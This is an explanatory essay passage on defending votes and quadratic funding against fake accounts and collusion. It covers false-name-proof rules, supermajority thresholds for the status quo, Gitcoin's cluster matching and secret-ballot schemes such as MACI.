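Conitzer's result assumes that extra votes are free. Wagman and Conitzer let each voter cast one vote for free and charge c for every further one, where c is a fraction of what winning is worth to the voter. The best false-name-proof rule for two options then gives the leader a winning chance of

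1/2 + c × (lead in votes),

up to certainty, and an option that gets all the votes always wins. An extra vote adds at most c to the chance of winning, so it is never worth more than its price. If c is 0.15, a lead of one vote gives a 65% chance, a lead of three gives 95%, and a lead of four is decisive. Large electorates rarely produce leads that small, so the rule almost always picks the majority's choice.

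How well this works depends on the stakes. At the American price of $0.26 for getting past a text-message check, c is 0.0026 if the result is worth $100 to each voter. A lead of 193 votes is then decisive, which is less than half the 400-vote margin when 10,000 people split 52 to 48. If somebody could win a treasury of $100 million, c is so small that a lead of 4,000 votes to 1,000 raises the majority's chance of winning from 50% to only 50.0008%.

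Groups can also share the cost of extra votes. In a 2 to 2 tie where an extra vote costs c = 0.15, A's two supporters can agree to buy one each. This raises their chance of winning from 50% to 80%, so each gains 0.30 for 0.15. A rule that removes this opportunity has to let votes affect the outcome much less. Wagman and Conitzer prove that when c is 0.1 and each option has between a third and two thirds of the support, such a rule picks the minority's option at least 40% of the time in very large electorates. They assume that group members keep their agreements, which would be hard for a group of thousands.

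### Favouring the status quo

Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, drop the condition that a voting rule must treat all options alike. Shapiro and Talmon had already argued in *Reality-Aware Social Choice* that the status quo deserves a special place on the ballot. For example, when a city proposes several new sites for its hospital, residents should also be able to vote to leave it where it is.

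These rules also have a different goal, which is to stop fake accounts from forcing through a change that most real voters reject or blocking one that all real voters want. People may still gain from creating fakes.

Let s be the share of accounts that are fake, and suppose that every account votes. To find a threshold that prevents a forced change, assume that all the fakes vote yes. Real voters make up a share 1 − s of the accounts, so a majority of them supports the change for certain only if the yes votes exceed

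s + (1 − s)/2 = (1 + s)/2.

Any lower threshold would fail, because the fakes could reach it with the help of slightly less than half of the real voters. To find out whether real voters can still bring about a change, assume that all the fakes vote no. The yes votes then come to at most 1 − s, so a unanimous real electorate succeeds only if

1 − s > (1 + s)/2, which means s < 1/3.

The table shows what this requires in a vote with 1,000 accounts.

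| Share of fakes | Yes votes needed | Real voters | Support needed among real voters if all fakes vote no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | more than 550 | 900 | 61% |
| 20% | more than 600 | 800 | 75% |
| 33% | more than 665 | 670 | 99% |
| 40% | more than 700 | 600 | impossible |

In the tenants' vote on paving over the garden, the motion passed 61 to 60 with the votes of 21 fake accounts. With that many fakes, the rule would have required more than 71 of the 121 votes, so the motion would have failed. But a motion that 71 of the 100 real tenants wanted would also have failed if the 21 fakes had opposed it.

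Like a DAO's requirement for a second, token-weighted vote, the rule favors defenders of the status quo. A 60% threshold lets 40% of the accounts block any change, even if every account is real. People who benefit from the status quo therefore have a reason to exaggerate the number of fake accounts.

Shahaf and colleagues suggest estimating the share of fake accounts by checking a random sample of voters, for instance by looking at their Facebook profiles, and adding a margin of safety. If reviewers judge 80 out of 400 accounts to be fake, the true share could be about 24% from sampling error alone, which raises the threshold from 60% to 62%. Mistakes by the reviewers can matter far more. In Gitcoin's round 14, the reviewers' estimate would have set the threshold at 61%, but more than one third of donors were flagged, and no threshold achieves both aims when the share of fake accounts is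 that high.

The same approach works for choosing a number. Suppose a club charges $20 a year, and its nine real members vote for fees of $10, $15, $20, $25, $30, $35, $40, $45 and $50. The middle vote is $30. Two fake members who vote for $500 would move it to $35. Because that is above the current fee, the rule discards the two highest votes and takes the middle of the rest, which is $30 again. If the fake members vote for $0 instead, the same steps give $20. Fake members can keep the fee closer to its current level than the real members want, but they can't push it past the real members' choice.

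Meir and colleagues show that when there are several proposals on the ballot, requiring one of them to clear the raised threshold gives the same protection as in a yes-or-no vote. Under this rule, the status quo can remain even if nobody voted for it.

### When real voters stay at home

All of this assumes that everybody votes. Meir and colleagues remove that assumption. Let a be the share of accounts whose real owners abstain. If all the abstainers might oppose the change, a proposal still needs yes votes from more than (1 + s)/2 of all accounts, but only 1 − s − a of them belong to real people who vote. Both aims are then achievable only if

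3s + 2a < 1,

and no other rule can do better. With 20% fakes, fewer than 20% of the accounts may abstain. If half abstain, the vote can't tolerate any fakes at all. Meir and colleagues describe 20% fakes with 20% abstainers as workable, and also 10% with 35%, but both pairs lie exactly on the limit, where their own theorem rules out success.

If the people who vote are a random sample of the real electorate, the condition relaxes to 3s + a < 1, which means that fakes must cast fewer than a third of the votes. Low turnout still makes this hard to meet. In a participatory budgeting programme in Cambridge, Massachusetts, about 4,800 of roughly 64,000 eligible residents (7.5%) voted. In such a poll, 2,400 fake accounts could cast a third of the votes.

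If absent voters delegate to people who share their views, the limit returns to one third. When the vote is to set a number, only a few voters need to be active for this to work. If 50 real voters chosen at random are active, the probability that none of them belongs to the tenth of the electorate just above the real median is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, whether the electorate has a thousand members or a million. So if everyone else delegates to the active voter whose preferred number is closest to their own, the result will probably be close to what full turnout would have produced.

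Real voters may instead delegate to fakes, or to people whose votes fakes control. Let d be the share of accounts whose owners lose their votes this way. By the same reasoning as before, the threshold has to rise to (1 + s)/2 + d, because those votes may all support a change that their owners oppose. And if the owners want a change, only 1 − s − d of the accounts vote for it. The condition becomes

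3s + 4d < 1.

If 20% of accounts are fake, the vote can tolerate hostile delegates controlling fewer than 10% of all accounts, or fewer than one in eight of those held by real voters. Bought accounts have the same effect as those controlled by hostile delegates, so even with no fakes, the vote could tolerate puppeteers controlling only a quarter of the accounts. On Idena, puppeteers controlled at least 40%, although the accounts in pools did not each have a vote.

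### Discounting pairs of donors

The supermajority rule ignores how accounts behave. Designers of quadratic funding have tried to use this behavior, since fake accounts and close allies tend to give to the same projects.

Their starting point is that a quadratic top-up is a sum over pairs of donors, each pair contributing 2√(cᵢcⱼ). If one donor gives $4 and another $9, the top-up is (2 + 3)² − 13 = $12, which is also 2√(4 × 9). Buterin (2019), in *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, proposed multiplying each pair's contribution by

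M / (M + T),

where T adds up √(cᵢcⱼ) over all the projects in the round and M is an amount that the organisers choose. The more two accounts give to the same projects, the less the sponsor adds for that pair. The table shows the top-up for two accounts that give equal amounts to a single project, with M set at $10.

| Each account gives | Ordinary top-up | Top-up with the discount |
|---|---|---|
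| $1 | $2 | $1.82 |
| $10 | $20 | $10 |
| $100 | $200 | $18.18 |
| $1,000 | $2,000 | $19.80 |

Two rich accomplices with a sham project could take almost the whole pool under the ordinary formula, but this one limits them to 2M, or $20.

The discount does much less against large numbers of fakes. The limit for k accounts is k(k − 1)M, or $3,800 for 20 accounts. Twenty fakes that give $1 each still attract $345, compared with $380 under the ordinary formula. Somebody with cheap accounts therefore does best by using many and giving little from each. Buterin suggested setting M lower for accounts that have passed weaker identity checks.

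Readers of Buterin's proposal on an Ethereum research forum also objected that people who care about the climate will keep funding the same projects, and the rule treats their agreement as coordination. Buterin replied that the discount starts afresh in each round, so it doesn't build up over the years, but conceded that the rule is harder on genuine strong preferences than ordinary quadratic funding is. He thinks this is often desirable, because close-knit groups already have ways of getting their members to contribute and need the subsidy less. That argument is reasonable for a wealthy professional association, but weaker for a poor neighbourhood whose members know each other well and have little money to pool.

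Another reader noted that two conspirators can avoid the discount by never giving to the same project and instead persuading strangers to support their sham projects. Buterin agreed, and doubted that any funding rule could distinguish a useful project from one that had fooled the same number of people into supporting it.

### Gitcoin's cluster matching

Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2023) report in *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding*, a summary of their paper *Beyond Collusion Resistance*, that pairwise discounting and a simple version of cluster matching, which counts donors as groups, both fail their formal test of resistance to collusion. They designed another version, connection-oriented cluster matching, that passes several such tests. Their rule discounts both friends who naturally support each other and conspirators who plan to, because they see no mathematical difference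 between the two.

Gitcoin adopted a version of the rule in late 2023. Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, set out the formula. For every pair of groups g and h, the project's top-up grows by

√(G × H),

where G is the money the project received from members of g who are not in h, and H is the money from members of h who are not in g. A donor who belongs to several groups is split among them, so that belonging to many groups brings no extra influence. A project therefore gets a large top-up only if people from different groups support it.

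Gitcoin knew little about its donors, so it treated each project as a group. Donors belong to a project's group in proportion to the share of their donations that goes to that project. Suppose 20 donors each give $1 to project P. The next table compares the top-ups before Gitcoin scales them to fit the pool.

| What else the 20 donors support | Quadratic funding | Cluster matching |
|---|---|---|
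| Nothing | $380 | $0 |
| All give $1 to the same second project | $380 | $0 |
| Ten give $1 to project Q, ten give $1 to project R | $380 | $10 |
| Each gives $1 to a different second project | $380 | $190 |

In the third row, each donor belongs half to P's group and half to the group of the other project they support. The ten donors who also support Q count for $5, and so do the ten who also support R. The formula gives √(5 × 5) = $5, and the pair counts twice, once in each order.

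Twenty fake accounts that give only to a sham project now earn nothing. To earn the $190 in the last row, their owner has to give another $20 to 20 other projects. That makes fraud more expensive, unless those projects are also part of the scheme and return the money. The ring of 33 projects that Gitcoin once found could have supplied all 20 of them. Gitcoin's staff vet projects before each round, so the protection depends partly on their vetting.

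Honest newcomers who give to only one project also earn it nothing. If the supporters of WarmOFF, the Romanian climate project, had given to no other project, this formula would have treated them the same as the fake accounts in the first row, even if Gitcoin had accepted that they were real beginners.

Round organisers could choose the old rule, cluster matching or a blend of the two. Of the 38 rounds between cluster matching's introduction and the study, 32 (84%) used it or a blend. These rounds gave away about $4 million of the $4.5 million total, a share that matches the study's headline adoption rate of 89%. This level of adoption shows that organisers liked the rule, but the study didn't measure how much money it kept away from fake accounts.

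Miller and colleagues also interviewed eight volunteers who had helped manage rounds. All eight thought the new rule distributed money better, and six had complained that the old one favoured the most popular projects. One objected that when several experienced donors independently conclude that the same projects are good, "people who come to that conclusion start getting penalized." Half the volunteers worried that smaller rewards for attracting donors would discourage people from taking part. The interviewers had designed the rule, which may have made the volunteers more polite about it, although the interviewers hadn't consulted any of them before and none worked for Gitcoin.

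The designers answer the complaint about communities with an example. One project would benefit two people, and another would benefit one person, whose many friends donate for that person's sake. Under quadratic funding, as the number of friends grows, the second project ends up with the whole pool, although it benefits fewer people. The example supports discounting donations made out of friendship. But cluster matching can't identify those donations, because it uses only the record of who gave to what, and donors who value the same project for themselves leave the same record.

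Simulations by Miller and colleagues compared the rules for 25 people in five groups deciding how much to give to one project. When people cared about each other's welfare, cluster matching produced outcomes closer to the best possible than quadratic funding did, even when the groups were a poor guide to who cared about whom. The simulations contained no fake accounts, and cluster matching used a ready-made list of groups rather than groups inferred from donations.

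### Weighting votes by confidence

Organisers often have some evidence that an account belongs to a separate person, but not enough to be sure. Gitcoin's trust bonus used such evidence to adjust the weight of donations. *Quadratic voting with continuous voter validity parameter*, a post on the same Ethereum forum, gives a formula that works for votes. Each account has a confidence score x between 0 and 1, and an account that spends y credits casts

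√(xy) votes.

A fully trusted account with 100 credits casts ten votes, as usual. Suppose its owner opens three more accounts and has to split the evidence among all four, so that each has a score of 0.25. With 25 credits, each account casts √(0.25 × 25) = 2.5 votes, and the total is still ten. The post includes a short proof that no division of the credits produces more votes, as long as one person's scores add up to no more than 1.

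If the scores add up to more than 1, the owner's votes grow with the square root of their sum. Four accounts with scores of 0.5 cast 14.1 votes, compared with 20 if the rule ignored the scores. The gain therefore depends on how much evidence a person can collect, and opening more accounts without evidence adds no votes.

Time spent in an online community fits the assumption fairly well, because somebody with four accounts has to divide their hours among them. Linked accounts that sell for a few dollars don't fit it, because an attacker can buy a full set for each wallet.

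The proof also assumes that the voter has a fixed stock of credits. If the organisers instead give each account 100 new credits, four accounts with scores of 0.25 cast five votes each, or 20 in all. If the organisers also scale the budget by the score, each account gets 25 credits and the total falls back to ten. But a real newcomer with a score of 0.25 then casts only 2.5 votes instead of ten.

### Ballots that nobody can prove

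Vote buyers need to know that they got what they paid for. If voters can't prove how they voted, a seller can take the money and vote as they please.

Organisers of a quadratic vote have to keep secret the list of amounts people spent and publish only the totals, because hiding which side each person supports does not stop someone from buying votes through other people. In *Towards Secure Quadratic Voting*, Park and Rivest consider a vote with real money in which one vote costs a cent, two cost four cents, and so on, and the organisers publish the amounts spent without names. Somebody who wants more votes for a candidate can tell two of the candidate's supporters to spend exactly $42.13 each, check that the figure appears twice on the list, and refund them both. This costs $84.26 and buys as many votes as one person could get for $168.52.

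Park and Rivest use wax to illustrate how this could work. A voter shows identification, pays v² and receives a block of wax weighing v grams, which she drops into a closed container for her candidate. Officials melt the wax in each container before weighing it, so nobody can recover the size of any block. In the electronic version, voters encrypt their ballots in a way that lets anyone add them up without decrypting them. Several trustees must then cooperate to decrypt the total.

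Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure (MACI), which Buterin outlined in 2019, adapts secret voting to blockchains, where every message is public.

1. Each eligible voter registers a public key, and keeps the matching private key.
2. The voter signs a ballot, encrypts it so that only a coordinator can read it, and posts it on the blockchain.
3. At any time before the deadline, the voter can send another encrypted message that replaces the key. The coordinator ignores ballots signed with the old key after that.
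4. After the deadline, the coordinator publishes the result with a zero-knowledge proof that it follows from the posted messages.

A voter who has taken a bribe can replace their key, then sign the ballot the buyer wants with the old key and show it to the buyer. The buyer can see that the ballot is on the blockchain but can't tell whether it counted. The coordinator can't change the result without invalidating the proof, but can read every ballot, so a corrupt coordinator could confirm to buyers how people voted.

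Secrecy also weakens vote-trading deals, which public ballots help to enforce. A buyer can still promise to pay a whole group if the result goes the buyer's way, though each member could then leave it to the others to produce that result.

None of this hinders someone who controls the accounts outright. A person who owns fake accounts needs no proof of how those accounts voted, and neither does someone whose hired workers never held the keys and so can't replace them. Both Park and Rivest's scheme and MACI need a reliable check on who may register, and Park and Rivest explicitly leave collusion among voters unsolved.

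Secret ballots can also make fake accounts harder to find. Anyone can notice fifty accounts that always vote alike on a public record, but under MACI only the coordinator can see the pattern.
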